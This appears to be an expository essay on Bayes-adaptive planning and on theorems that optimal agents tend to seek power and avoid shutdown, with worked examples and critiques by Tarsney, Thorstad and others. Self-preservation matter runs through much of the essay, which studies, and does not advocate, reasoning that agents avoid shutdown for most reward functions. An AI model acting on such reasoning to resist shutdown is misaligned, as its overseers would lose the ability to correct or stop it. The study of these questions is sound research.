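# Bayes-adaptive planning and the value of keeping options open under uncertain dynamics

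## Planning with known and with unknown dynamics

Bayes-adaptive planning is the theory of how to act well in an environment without knowing how it works. An agent (anything that picks actions and collects rewards, such as a person, firm or program) starts with a list of ways the environment might work and a probability for each. It updates those probabilities as it sees the results of its actions, and it takes into account what it will learn later when choosing each action. The idea dates from the late 1950s, and researchers in operations research, control theory and machine learning have since worked on it.

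The question is whether an agent that is unsure how its world works has more or less reason to keep its options open. An agent loses an option when it takes an action that puts some outcome permanently out of reach, such as spending the last of the money or letting someone switch it off. For agents that know how their world works, Alexander Turner and colleagues have proved, in work published since 2019, that under certain symmetry conditions most reward functions favour the action that leaves more outcomes within reach. Their proofs assume this knowledge. Without it, intuition supports both answers. An agent that cannot yet tell which outcome it will want has a reason to keep them all within reach until it finds out. But an agent that does not know which outcomes its actions lead to may get little use out of its options, and may lose one by accident.

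### When the agent knows the rules

The standard model of step-by-step choice is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the dynamics, a reward for each state and a discount rate. The dynamics give the probabilities of the next state for each state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward *t* steps ahead by γ^t.

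A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Its value from a given state is the discounted sum of rewards that an agent following it can expect from there, and the optimal value *V\** is the highest value that any policy reaches. Ghavamzadeh, Mannor, Pineau and colleagues (2016), in the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, set out the condition that optimal values satisfy, the Bellman optimality equation. With finitely many states and with rewards attached to states it reads:

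$$V^*(s)=\max_a\Big[R(s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^*(s')\Big]$$

The optimal value of a state *s* is the reward at *s* plus the discounted average of the optimal value of the next state, if the agent takes the best action now.

A second way of writing the value is more useful for questions about options. Write out the expected discounted return of a policy π and swap the order of the two sums:

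$$V^{\pi}(s)=\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\sum_{x}\Pr(s_t=x)\,R(x)=\sum_{x}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\Pr(s_t=x)\Big]R(x)$$

The bracket on the right contains no rewards. It is the discounted number of times the agent can expect to be in state *x*. Collect these numbers for all states into one list and the result is the visit distribution of the policy, *f*. Collect the rewards into another list, *r*, and the value is the dot product of the two, *f · r*: multiply entry by entry, then add up. (Where rewards depend on the action too, the same derivation works with visits to state-action pairs.)

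For example, suppose γ = 0.9 and an agent steps from its starting state straight into an absorbing state, which it can never leave. The entries are then 1 visit for the starting state and 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9 discounted visits for the absorbing state. If the reward is 0.2 in the starting state and 1 in the absorbing state, the value is 0.2 × 1 + 1 × 9 = 9.2. The discounted visits add up to 1/(1 − γ) = 10 under any policy, so the choice of policy affects only how they are divided among the states.

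The dynamics determine a set of visit distributions, one for each policy, and the reward function determines which is best. When an agent gives up an option, it removes distributions from this set. POWER, Turner and colleagues' measure of how much reward an agent can get from a state on average over many reward functions, is based on the same idea. All of this assumes that there is a single set and that the agent knows what it contains.

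### Adding the belief to the state

An agent that does not know the dynamics cannot compute its visit distributions, because the probabilities in the bracket depend on those dynamics. The Bayesian solution is to include the agent's uncertainty about the dynamics in the model. Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012) give a compact version of this construction in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*.

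A Bayesian agent begins with a prior, which assigns a probability to each candidate transition rule before any experience. It assumes that one of these rules is true and stays true throughout. The agent then acts, observes where it lands and applies Bayes' rule, which multiplies each candidate's prior probability by the probability of all the transitions observed so far under that candidate, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. This shifts probability toward the rules under which the observed transitions were likely.

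Duff and Barto (1996), in *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems*, work through a case with two states and two actions. After each action, the agent either stays in its current state or jumps to the other, so there are four unknown probabilities of staying, one for each pairing of state and action. The agent can track each probability with two counts, one for stays and one for jumps. Both start at 1, so the predicted chance of staying is initially 1/2. If the agent takes action 1 in state 1 and stays, the counts for that pairing become (2, 1) and the predicted chance of staying next time is 2/3. The other three pairings keep their counts of (1, 1) because the prior treats the four probabilities as independent. A prior that linked them would let the agent learn about one action by trying another.

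The next move is the one that matters. Redefine "state" to mean the physical state together with the current belief. Duff and Barto call this pair a hyperstate; in their example it is the physical state plus eight counts. Guez and colleagues use the physical state plus the whole history of states and actions, which carries the same information less compactly. From a hyperstate (*s*, *b*), with *b* the belief, an action leads to a new physical state with a probability that averages over the candidate rules θ:

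$$P(s'\mid s,b,a)=\sum_{\theta} b(\theta)\,P_\theta(s'\mid s,a)$$

The belief then moves too, but chance plays no further part in that. Once the agent sees *s′*, Bayes' rule fixes the new belief *b′*. Substituting hyperstates for states in the Bellman equation gives, in essentially the form in which Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes it:

$$V^*(s,b)=\max_a\Big[R(s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,b,a)\,V^*(s',b')\Big]$$

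The final term includes the value of learning. If an action is likely to teach the agent something, the resulting beliefs *b′* allow better choices later, which raises *V\**(*s′*, *b′*) on average. The agent therefore needs no separate bonus for curiosity.

This enlarged problem, the Bayes-adaptive MDP (BAMDP), is itself an MDP with known dynamics. The agent does not know how the world works, but it can calculate how likely each observation is under its current beliefs and how that observation would change them, so it knows the transition probabilities between hyperstates. Asmuth and Littman (2012) state in *Learning is planning* that the Bayes-optimal way to behave in an unknown MDP is the optimal way to behave in the known MDP over beliefs. The Bayes-optimal policy has the highest expected return under the prior, taking into account what the agent will learn along the way. Dimitrakakis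 (2011) cautions in *Robust Bayesian reinforcement learning through tight lower bounds* that this policy need not be optimal in the true environment. It is the best policy for someone who believes that the environment was drawn from the prior at the outset.

The standard citations for the construction are Martin (1967), in *Bayesian Decision Problems and Markov Chains*, and Duff (2002), in the dissertation *Optimal learning*; Guez and colleagues follow both. Duff and Barto trace the root idea to a 1959 paper by Richard Bellman and Robert Kalaba. Van Hee (1978), in a monograph on Markov chains with an incompletely known transition law, credits a 1961 work of Bellman's with observing that the problem can be turned into an equivalent one with a completely known law. Van Hee names Karl Hinderer's 1970 treatment as the first systematic proof, for countably many states and actions. Duff defined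 optimality with respect to a distribution of environments that the agent is likely to meet, and tried to approximate it while keeping the full Bayesian model.

The equivalent problem with known dynamics is still hard to solve. Van Hee points out that it has infinitely many states even when the original has finitely many, because there is a continuum of possible beliefs. With two states and two actions, there are four possible continuations at each step, so ten steps produce 4^10 = 1,048,576 different histories. Van Hee reports that Martin found examples of that size very time-consuming. Practical planners therefore approximate the calculation that the theory assumes an agent can carry out.

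In a BAMDP, the reward of a hyperstate depends only on its physical part. An agent in the same room with two different beliefs is in two different hyperstates, but both have the same reward. In an ordinary MDP, a modeller can give every state its own reward. This difference matters when applying results about MDPs to BAMDPs.

### A two-step example

In a toy problem with invented numbers, an agent chooses twice between a risky action and a safe one, with no discounting. The risky action pays 1 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, while the safe action always pays 0.55. The risky action succeeds with probability 0.9 in a good environment and 0.1 in a bad one, and the agent gives each environment a prior probability of one half. Both actions are available at the second step, whatever the agent chose at the first.

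An informed agent has the same rewards but knows the true dynamics from the start. In the good environment, it takes the risky action twice, for an expected return of 1.8. In the bad one, it takes the safe action twice and gets 1.10. Its expected return, averaged over the prior, is 1.45.

At the other end is an agent that settles on one action in advance and repeats it. Always taking the risky action brings 0.5 × 1.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 1.00. Always playing safe brings 1.10, so the best fixed action is the safe one. (Mixed schedules do no better: one risky step and one safe step, in an order fixed beforehand, bring 1.05.)

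The Bayes-optimal agent starts with the risky action. Its expected reward at that step is only 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, less than the safe 0.55. What it gains is a better-informed second step. After a success, Bayes' rule puts the probability of the good environment at 0.9, and the chance that the risky action succeeds again is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so the agent repeats it. After a failure that chance is 0.18, and the agent plays safe. Success and failure are equally likely at the first step, so the total is

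0.5 + 0.5 × 0.82 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 1.185.

The trial lowers the expected reward by 0.05 at the first step and raises it by 0.135 at the second, from 0.55 to 0.685. With a discount factor γ, the trial would reduce the total expected reward if 0.135γ were less than 0.05, which happens when γ is below about 0.37. Guez, Silver and Dayan (2014), in *Better Optimism By Bayes*, observe more generally that an agent that cares little about later rewards has little reason to explore.

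When the dynamics are unknown, the value is still the dot product of expected visits and rewards, with the visits averaged over the prior. The Bayes-optimal agent expects 0.91 successes, 0.59 failures and 0.5 safe payments, so its value is 0.91 × 1 + 0.59 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 1.185, as before.

Averaging the two candidate environments to shorten the calculation would be a mistake. In the average environment, the risky action succeeds half the time, the safe action is always better, and the best total is 1.10. Duff and Barto discuss an old heuristic that does something similar. It computes the best policy for the average rule, acts on it, updates and repeats. With these numbers, it would keep choosing the safe action because it would learn nothing about the risky one. Duff and Barto quote a 1965 warning that such a method may never discover a good policy that initially looked bad.

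| Agent | Good environment | Bad environment | Average under the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 1.800 | 1.100 | 1.450 |
| Bayes-optimal | 1.765 | 0.605 | 1.185 |
| Always safe | 1.100 | 1.100 | 1.100 |
| Always risky | 1.800 | 0.200 | 1.000 |

The order in the last column, informed first, then adaptive, then fixed, does not depend on the numbers. Write *p*(μ) for the prior probability of environment μ and *V* for the value of a policy in it. Then

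$$\max_{\text{fixed }\pi}\sum_{\mu}p(\mu)V^{\pi}_{\mu}\;\le\;\max_{\pi}\sum_{\mu}p(\mu)V^{\pi}_{\mu}\;\le\;\sum_{\mu}p(\mu)\max_{\pi}V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

The left-hand inequality holds because a learner can ignore what it sees and follow any fixed plan, so its best policy is at least as good as the best fixed plan. The right-hand inequality holds because an informed agent can follow the learner's policy in every environment, but can also choose a different policy for each. In the formula, this moves the maximum inside the sum. Dimitrakakis uses both inequalities to bound the Bayes-optimal value from below and above, since it takes too much computation to find exactly. The informed and adaptive values are equal when the prior puts all its weight on one environment, and also when a single policy is best in every environment the agent considers possible.

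The two inequalities differ in robustness. The informed agent does at least as well as any other in each environment, as the first two columns show. The learner does better than the fixed plan only on average under the prior. In the bad environment, the learner gets 0.605, little more than half of what the agent that never tries the risky action gets. If bad environments were more common than the prior assumes, the learner could do worse than that agent over many trials.

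The ordering also compares agents with different knowledge, while the question of whether to give up options requires comparing the actions available to one agent. The informed agent's higher expected return does not determine whether it or the learner has the stronger reason to avoid an absorbing state. Uncertainty can lower the value of every action and still raise the value of one relative to another.

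### Chance, unknown dynamics and hidden states

"The agent does not know what will happen" can mean several things, and writers on planning easily confuse them. The toy problem helps distinguish these meanings because three versions of it start with the same 0.5 probability that the risky action succeeds.

In one version, the risky action succeeds with probability 0.5, and the agent knows this. The uncertainty comes from chance in the world, so the agent cannot predict the outcome, but it also has nothing to learn, because a success at the first step leaves the probability at 0.5 for the second. Playing safe twice is best and has a value of 1.10. An ordinary MDP covers this case without any addition, since its dynamics can be random.

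In the version worked out above, the dynamics are unknown. The success rate is either 0.9 or 0.1, it never changes, and each outcome is evidence about which it is. The value is 1.185. The extra 0.085 comes entirely from using the first outcome to predict the second.

In the remaining version, the agent knows the dynamics but not the current state. The risky action depends on a machine that is either in good order or out of order, with equal chances at the start, and that switches condition between steps with probability 0.2. The agent cannot see the machine's condition. A success now makes good order 90 per cent likely at that moment, but only 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 likely at the next step, so the chance of a second success is 0.74 × 0.9 + 0.26 × 0.1 = 0.692. After a failure the agent plays safe, as before. The value is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.692 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 1.121. Observing the first outcome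 still helps, but less than it would if the machine's condition were fixed, because the condition may change before the next step.

The usual model for hidden states is the partially observable MDP, or POMDP, in which the agent receives observations that depend on the state without always revealing it. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues give the example of an online shop that can see what is in a customer's basket but not the customer's age. Formally, the BAMDP is a special case in which the agent observes the physical state, and the hidden part of the state is the unknown transition rule, which never changes. Ross, Kreitmann and colleagues (2011) extend the Bayes-adaptive model to agents that must learn the rules and keep track of a hidden state at the same time.

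Turner and colleagues' theorems allow the dynamics to be random, but they assume the agent already knows which dynamics it faces.

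## Why most reward functions favour more options when the dynamics are known

Researchers in AI safety have long suspected that capable agents with very different goals would want some of the same things, such as staying switched on. This idea is usually called instrumental convergence, and sceptics have answered that its proponents are projecting human drives onto machines. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to settle part of the dispute by proof. They fixed an environment, assumed an agent that knows the environment's dynamics and plans perfectly, and asked which actions are optimal for most reward functions.

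### POWER and optimality probability

Their first example has eight states. From the start, the agent can shut down, enter a room on the left or enter a room on the right. None of these moves can be undone. Shutdown is an absorbing state. Each room has an entrance, which the agent passes through once, and two further states. In the right-hand room, the agent can stay in either of these two states or move between them. In the left-hand room, it can stay in only one of them, and if it moves to the other, it must return on the next step.

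The right-hand room looks like the better place to be for an agent with unknown tastes. Turner and colleagues make this exact with a measure that they call POWER:

$$\text{POWER}(s)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s)-R(s)\big]$$

The expectation is over a distribution of reward functions *R*. The formula subtracts the reward at *s* because the agent is already there and cannot control that reward. The factor in front turns a discounted sum of later rewards into an average per step, which keeps the measure finite as γ approaches 1.

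Suppose the reward of each state is an independent uniform draw between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down receives the same reward at every step, so its POWER is the average draw, 1/2. An agent in the right-hand room can compare two rewards and settle in the state with the larger one, so its POWER is the average of the larger of two draws, 2/3. The left-hand room falls in between. An agent that starts in the state where it can stay gets the larger of two rewards at every other step, but must be in its starting state at the steps in between. Its POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or about 0.59 at γ = 0.9.

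A patient agent can lose much POWER in a single step only if it cannot easily undo that step. If two states can reach each other in one step with certainty and all rewards lie between 0 and 1, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ, which is 0.01 at γ = 0.99.

High POWER at a state does not by itself show that an agent will go there, so Turner and colleagues also use the optimality probability of an action, which is the probability that some optimal policy takes it when the reward function is drawn from a given distribution. If the example had no left-hand room and the agent cared only about its long-run average reward, it could settle in any of three states. Under independent uniform rewards, each is equally likely to be the best, so shutting down has an optimality probability of 1/3 and going right has 2/3.

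Both measures depend on the distribution of reward functions. If the distribution always puts the only reward on the shutdown state, that state has the highest POWER. A general theory therefore has to compare reward functions without assuming a particular distribution over them.

### The proof by swapping rewards

The solution is to group reward functions into orbits. A reward function's orbit contains every version of it made by permuting which state gets which reward. If a reward function gives 1 to one state and 0 to the rest, its orbit has one member for each state. Distributions over reward functions have orbits formed in the same way.

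A claim then holds "for most reward functions" if, in every orbit, at least as many members strictly favour the first alternative as strictly favour the second. This is weaker than the everyday meaning of "most", because a tie is enough and members that favour neither alternative do not count. For example, if every state has the same reward, the orbit's only member is indifferent, so the condition holds with zero members favouring each alternative. But the condition must hold in every orbit, so it covers even unusual sets of reward values.

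In the earlier example with shutdown and two rooms, the rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these three states in six ways. The start's reward can stay fixed because it does not affect the long-run average. Shutdown has the reward of 3 in two of the six assignments, and one of the rooms has it in the other four. Swapping shutdown's reward with either room's turns an assignment that favours shutdown into one that favours that room.

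The general proof uses the same swap. As before, a policy's value is the dot product of its visit distribution with the rewards. A set A of visit distributions contains a copy of a set B if some exchange φ of pairs of states turns every member of B into a member of A. The exchange leaves unpaired states fixed, and applying it twice restores the original.

Let *B*(*r*) be the highest value that the larger set offers under rewards *r*, and *S*(*r*) the highest value that the smaller set offers. Suppose that *r* strictly favours the smaller set, so *S*(*r*) > *B*(*r*). Now exchange the rewards according to φ. Then

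$$B(\varphi r)\;\ge\;S(r)\;>\;B(r)\;\ge\;S(\varphi r)$$

The left-hand inequality holds because the larger set includes a relabelled copy of the smaller set's best visit distribution. Relabelling rewards and visits in the same way leaves their dot product unchanged, so the copy is worth as much under the new rewards as the original was under the old. The right-hand inequality follows from the same argument in reverse, because every visit distribution in the smaller set has a copy in the larger set that is worth as much under the old rewards as the original is under the new.

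So φ*r* strictly favours the larger set. Since φ never maps two reward functions to the same one, every orbit member that favours the smaller set has its own partner that favours the larger. At least as many orbit members therefore favour the larger set as favour the smaller. The argument does not assume that the agent likes having options. The agent will use only one of them, and the others matter because one of them would be the best under a different reward function.

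### What the theorems require

Applying this to a choice between two actions takes some care, because the agent may have further actions available and may be able to come back. In Proposition 6.9, Turner and colleagues compare an action *a* with an action *a′* at a state *s*. They require that the visit distributions that begin with *a* contain a copy of those that begin with *a′*. Two conclusions follow, each with a condition of its own:

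- If the agent cannot return to *s* after taking *a′*, then for most bounded distributions of reward functions, *a* leads on average to states with at least as much POWER.
- If the agent can reach the states that lie beyond *a* and *a′* only by starting with one of those actions (or an action with identical effects), then for most distributions *a* is at least as likely to be optimal.

Both conclusions hold at every discount rate. The second needs its condition because swapping rewards could otherwise raise the value of a third action that leads to the same states, and that action might then beat *a*. The preference is one-sided if *a* also offers a visit distribution that lies outside the copy and is uniquely optimal for some reward function and discount rate.

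In the eight-state example, going right meets these conditions when compared with going left, but not when compared with shutting down. The agent reaches the shutdown state in one step, but on the right it has to pass through an entrance before it reaches a state where it can stay. No visit distribution on the right is therefore a relabelled version of the one for shutdown.

For an impatient agent, the extra step can reverse the result. Suppose γ = 0.5 and the only states are the start, shutdown, the right-hand entrance and the two states beyond it. Shutting down is then worth the reward of the shutdown state, and going right is worth the average of the entrance's reward and the better of the two rewards beyond. If the start has reward 0 and the other four states have rewards 1, 0.95, 0.85 and 0 in some order, shutting down is better in 14 of the 24 arrangements. For example, a reward of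 0.95 at shutdown beats the average of 1 and 0.85, which is 0.925. If the start's reward is permuted too, shutting down is still better in 32 of the 60 distinct arrangements in the full orbit.

Theorem 6.13 avoids the problem by considering agents that maximise long-run average reward, the limiting case as γ approaches 1. Rewards collected on the way to the agent's long-run behaviour don't affect this average. It depends only on the reward function and the recurrent state distribution, which is the share of time the agent spends in each state in the long run. Suppose that, from some state, the agent can reach two sets of these distributions, *D* and *D′*, and that *D* contains a copy of *D′*. Suppose also that the remaining distributions that could be strictly best involve none of the states in *D* or *D′*. Then for most reward functions, an optimal agent is at least as likely to end up in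 *D* as in *D′*.

Shutdown is the simplest application. Corollary 6.14 applies to any state *x* in which the agent can settle, provided it can reach at least one other such state. For most reward functions, an average-optimal policy is at least as likely to end up elsewhere as to stay permanently in *x*. If the agent can reach a third such state, the reverse does not also hold for most reward functions. The corollary covers only where the agent ends up, so the agent might still pass through *x* on its way elsewhere. But an agent can't leave an absorbing state such as shutdown, so a tendency to avoid ending there is also a tendency to avoid entering it at all.

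Turner and colleagues illustrate this with a position in the video game Pac-Man where going left means immediate death and the other directions leave thousands of possible long-run outcomes. Under the same dynamics, most reward functions that could replace the game's scoring still make it optimal not to go left.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems cover only a narrow setting, finite MDPs in which the agent sees the full state and acts optimally. In most real tasks, the agent sees only part of the state, and trained policies are rarely optimal. Their paper includes a version of POWER for agents with poor policies. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) later extended the approach beyond optimal policies and full observability in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*.

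They also warn that irregular randomness in the dynamics can make the required symmetry hard to find. Suppose shutdown is certain, as before, but the agent reaches its chosen room with probability only 0.9 and otherwise lands in the other room for good. The agent knows these odds. Swapping states cannot turn a certain outcome into a 90–10 gamble, so Theorem 6.13 no longer applies, and its conclusion can fail. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 0.95 and 0 to shutdown and the two rooms. Shutting down is best when its reward is 1, and also when its reward is 0.95, because the best gamble between the rooms is then worth only 0.9. Shutdown is therefore optimal in four of the six assignments, even though there are two rooms, because the agent cannot reliably reach the room it chooses.

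### When more options are not better, and when options have no order

The definition of POWER does not guarantee that optimal agents seek it, and Turner and colleagues give a counterexample. After one action, the agent can reach three final states, and after another, only two of those three. With independent uniform rewards and γ at its limit of 1, POWER is 3/4 after the first action and 2/3 after the second, which are the average maximums of three draws and two draws. Yet the action with more POWER is optimal for only 1/3 of reward functions.

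This happens because the two actions lead to mostly the same final states. The extra final state is the best of the three for only a third of reward functions. For the other two thirds, the agent can reach its preferred state by either route, and the route through the extra option takes longer. POWER measures the mean of what the agent can achieve, so a large gain for a minority of reward functions can raise it without changing which action the majority favour. The counterexample does not apply to Theorem 6.13, which requires a proper fork, where the two branches lead to separate sets of final states. Such forks are probably common where actions are irreversible, but where paths rejoin, counting the reachable outcomes is not enough to determine which action most reward functions favour.

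A more basic difficulty is that many choices close some options and open others, and it may be unclear whether the agent ends up with more or fewer. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, studies this without discounted rewards, using agents that move through finite decision trees and have a utility for each final outcome. Each position in a tree gives the agent a set of lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) to choose from. Tarsney assumes that the utilities come from a process that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no assignment of utilities in advance and almost never makes the agent indifferent between all outcomes. He then compares positions in four ways.

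| Relation | Condition for more power | Choice of a random agent between the two |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | The available lotteries include all of the other position's, and more | More likely to choose it than not |
| Interiority | The other position's lotteries all lie strictly inside the available set | Chooses it with probability 1 |
| Permuted inclusion | Inclusion holds after relabelling outcomes | At least as likely to choose it |
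| Permuted interiority | Interiority holds after relabelling outcomes | More likely to choose it than not |

Permuted inclusion is the closest to "contains a copy of", but it yields only the weak conclusion, even when the inclusion is strict. In Tarsney's example, one branch has a single lottery that gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 the probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). The other branch has two lotteries, with probabilities (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping outcomes 1 and 2 turns the single lottery into one of the pair, so the second branch has strictly more power. But every lottery gives outcome 3 the same probability, so the agent's choice depends only on whether it prefers outcome 1 or outcome 2. Those preferences are equally likely, so the additional lottery doesn't make the agent more likely to choose the second branch than the first.

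Many pairs of positions fit none of the four relations, and Tarsney proves that no better definition can fix this. For example, suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, which leaves equal chances of the other nine. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/12, which leaves the rest at 1/12 each. An agent that values nine of the outcomes at 1 and the tenth at 0 prefers the first position, where its expected value is 1 rather than 11/12. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the other nine at 0 prefers the second, where its expected value is 1/4 rather than 1/9.

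Which position a random agent is more likely to choose therefore depends on which kind of agent is more common, and Tarsney's assumptions allow either. No single ranking of positions by power can predict the choice under every distribution of utilities that those assumptions allow. Which action leaves more options sometimes depends on what the agent wants.

An agent with absolute power could bring about any outcome with certainty, so whatever its utilities, no other position could be worth more to it. By continuity, nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney concludes that convergence will be more useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a good chance of near-absolute power than that of agents with many rivals, for whom pursuing power is risky and means giving up other things they might want. The counting argument is therefore strongest where one branch dominates, as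 survival usually does when the alternative is a single absorbing state.

### From counting reward functions to predicting agents

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) raises three objections to using these theorems as evidence that AI could permanently disempower humanity. He slightly overstates the results when he simplifies them. In his version, shutdown loses at every discount rate in the eight-state example, but the step through the entrance prevents this. His objections do not depend on the overstatement.

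One of Thorstad's objections is what he calls premise shifting. The argument for catastrophe depends on agents pursuing power to the point of disempowering humanity, but the theorems support only the weaker claim that agents will tend to preserve options and avoid shutdown. Thorstad remarks that money would help him with many of his goals, but he still would not rob a bank, because he values other things too. Turner and colleagues do suggest that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they label this a conjecture. I think Thorstad's objection is fair.

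 It limits what the theorems contribute to an argument about catastrophe, and it leaves their conclusion about keeping options open where it was.

Thorstad's more serious objection, the Dreamland problem, replaces the shutdown state with a large network of states, each one step from every other. The agent can never leave this network, whose states stand for harmless internal activities such as counting sheep. If the network is big enough, it contains a copy of everything that either room offers, and the theorems then imply that most reward functions favour entering it. According to Thorstad, defenders of the theorems have two options. They can accept this result, in which case designers could make agents safe by giving them a Dreamland. Or they can reply that a sensible agent would see that these states are much alike and value them alike, in which case counting states is not a good guide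 to what agents will do.

The second response seems better, and its drawback is easy to calculate. Suppose that Dreamland has ten states, the only alternative is a room with two, the agent can stay in any of the twelve, and rewards are independent and uniform. The best state is in Dreamland with probability 10/12. If all ten Dreamland states must share one reward, Dreamland has one draw to the room's two, and the probability falls to 1/3. The dynamics are the same in both cases, but the restricted set of reward functions no longer allows the swaps that the proof relies on. The counting argument therefore requires both symmetrical dynamics and that the reward functions an agent might plausibly have can assign different rewards to different states.

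Thorstad's remaining objection is that permutations are "motivationally inert". He imagines an agent in the eight-state example that assigns a value of 3 to shutdown, 2 to each of the two inner states on the left, 1 to each of the two on the right, and 0 elsewhere. This agent shuts down, but it would go right if the 3 were swapped with one of the 1s, or left if the 3 were swapped with one of the 2s. However, the agent acts on the values it has, and what it would do with other values matters only if it could easily have had them. Thorstad compares a person who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Listing further crimes that the person could commit adds many permutations in which crime ranks highest, but does not make crime more likely.

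Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this, noting that "most" gives every member of an orbit equal weight, that some members may be more likely than others in practice, and that designers try to specify good rewards. Unequal weights can easily overturn a majority. In the earlier example with rewards 1, 2 and 3, two of the six arrangements favour shutdown. If each of those two is five times as likely as each of the others, the agent shuts down with probability 10/14. The theorems therefore support a prediction only if there is also reason to think that the process producing reward functions does not favour the minority this strongly.

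Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, offer such a reason, which is that training constrains a goal only through the situations that come up in training. They define the training-compatible goal set as the reward functions under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal, and assume the agent ends up with a random member of it. Rewards for states the agent never visited are unconstrained, so swapping them among those states produces another member of the set.

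They then place the agent in a new situation, where it can shut down or carry on, and where it can't reach any state from training. The agent receives the reward for shutdown once, but it can receive a state's reward repeatedly if it can keep returning there. Such a state qualifies if the agent is patient enough for the expected discounted number of visits to exceed 1. (A state that takes three steps to reach, and in which the agent can then stay, qualifies when γ is above about 0.62.) If shutting down is optimal, its reward must be larger than that of any qualifying state, and swapping the two rewards makes carrying on better. With *n* qualifying states there are *n* different swaps, so each goal for which shutdown is optimal has at least *n* counterparts for which carrying on is better. Leaving ties aside, avoiding shutdown is therefore optimal for at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals, or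 90 per cent when *n* is 9.

The proof also assumes that no reward is negative. This matters because an agent that expects only negative rewards has a good reason to end them by shutting down. But the weakest assumption is that the reward function is drawn at random from the compatible set, which Krakovna and Kramar list among their simplifying assumptions. In their example from the game CoinRun, an agent trained with the coin always at the end of the level still went to the end when the coin was elsewhere. Its goal was wrong but closely related to what had earned reward in training. A random draw from all the reward functions compatible with training would mostly have produced goals unrelated to either the coin or the end of the level. Training seems to select among compatible goals in a patterned way, and experiments are needed to find out whether that pattern makes shutdown more or less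 likely.

Turner had by then come to reject this use of his work. In May 2023 he wrote that his account of the theorems was correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment", the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. He argued that the theorems misdescribe what reward does in training. Reward is usually a signal for adjusting a network's parameters, and a network trained this way need not contain a reward function or behave optimally for one. He objected to the assumption that trained agents learn a training-compatible goal for the same reason.

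This is a serious objection to predictions about trained networks, and the proofs above don't resolve it. It is a weaker objection to the theorems as results about planning, because an agent that computes an optimal policy for a given reward function satisfies their optimality assumption by definition, even if few real systems do this. Thorstad's objection about weights still applies, because someone has to specify which reward functions the agent is likely to have.

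## The case that the counting argument survives uncertainty

The theorems assume that the agent knows its dynamics, but the swap at the centre of their proof does not depend on this. It needs two sets of vectors, a list of rewards, and an agent that prefers the vector whose dot product with the rewards is highest. In August 2021 Turner argued that the results apply beyond MDPs, to any agent that chooses from a finite set of lotteries over outcomes by maximising expected utility. He had expected that dropping the assumption that the agent sees the full state would be very hard, but he worked out the basics in half an hour of conversation.

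### Lotteries in place of states

Turner and Tadepalli write each lottery as a list of probabilities, one for each outcome. An outcome can be a final state, a whole sequence of states or the receipt of a physical object. The lottery's expected utility is the dot product of these probabilities with the outcomes' utilities. Visit distributions can also be written this way, since multiplying their entries by 1 − γ makes them add up to 1.

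The proof does not depend on where the probabilities come from. A button might open a door with probability 0.9 because the mechanism jams one time in ten. Or the mechanism might never jam, but the agent is only 90 per cent sure that the button controls the door. A single press gives the same lottery in both cases, and so the same expected utility. A plan with several presses can give different lotteries, because in the second case the agent learns from the first press whether the button controls the door, but each plan still produces one definite lottery over outcomes.

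On this view, uncertainty about the dynamics changes which lotteries the agent can choose from, but not how it ranks them. The counting argument then holds whenever the set of lotteries available after one action still contains a copy of the set available after the other.

The lottery version also bounds the strength of the tendency from below. Turner and colleagues had asked whether an environment with a million suitable exchanges of states would show a stronger tendency than one with a single exchange, and Turner and Tadepalli prove that it can. Suppose the larger set contains *n* copies of the smaller, each made by its own exchange, and that no exchange disturbs the other copies or changes the agent's full set of lotteries. Then, in every orbit, at least *n* times as many members strictly favour the larger set as strictly favour the smaller. If ties count as favouring the larger set, at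 least *n*/(*n* + 1) of every orbit favours it.

### Agents that learn, and agents that choose badly

Turner and Tadepalli also drop the assumption that the agent maximises anything. They consider decision rules that take a setting, such as a utility function, and return a choice. The counting argument works for any such rule that is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another, meaning that a fixed permutation turns every setting that favours the first set into one that favours the second.

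Their example is a simplified Pac-Man with three final outcomes (death, a cherry and an apple) and utilities of 10, 5 and 0. Survival is optimal in four of the six ways to assign them. An agent that minimises utility also survives in four of the six, because death has the lowest utility in only two. An agent that picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3 always survives in two cases and has an even chance in the other four. This agent still meets the counting condition, but four of the six cases are ties, so a decision rule can meet the condition while favouring survival only slightly.

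The most general of these results covers every rule whose choice depends only on the expected utilities of the available lotteries. A Bayes-optimal agent follows such a rule because it picks the policy with the highest expected return under its prior. To apply the result in a given case, one still has to show that the required copies exist.

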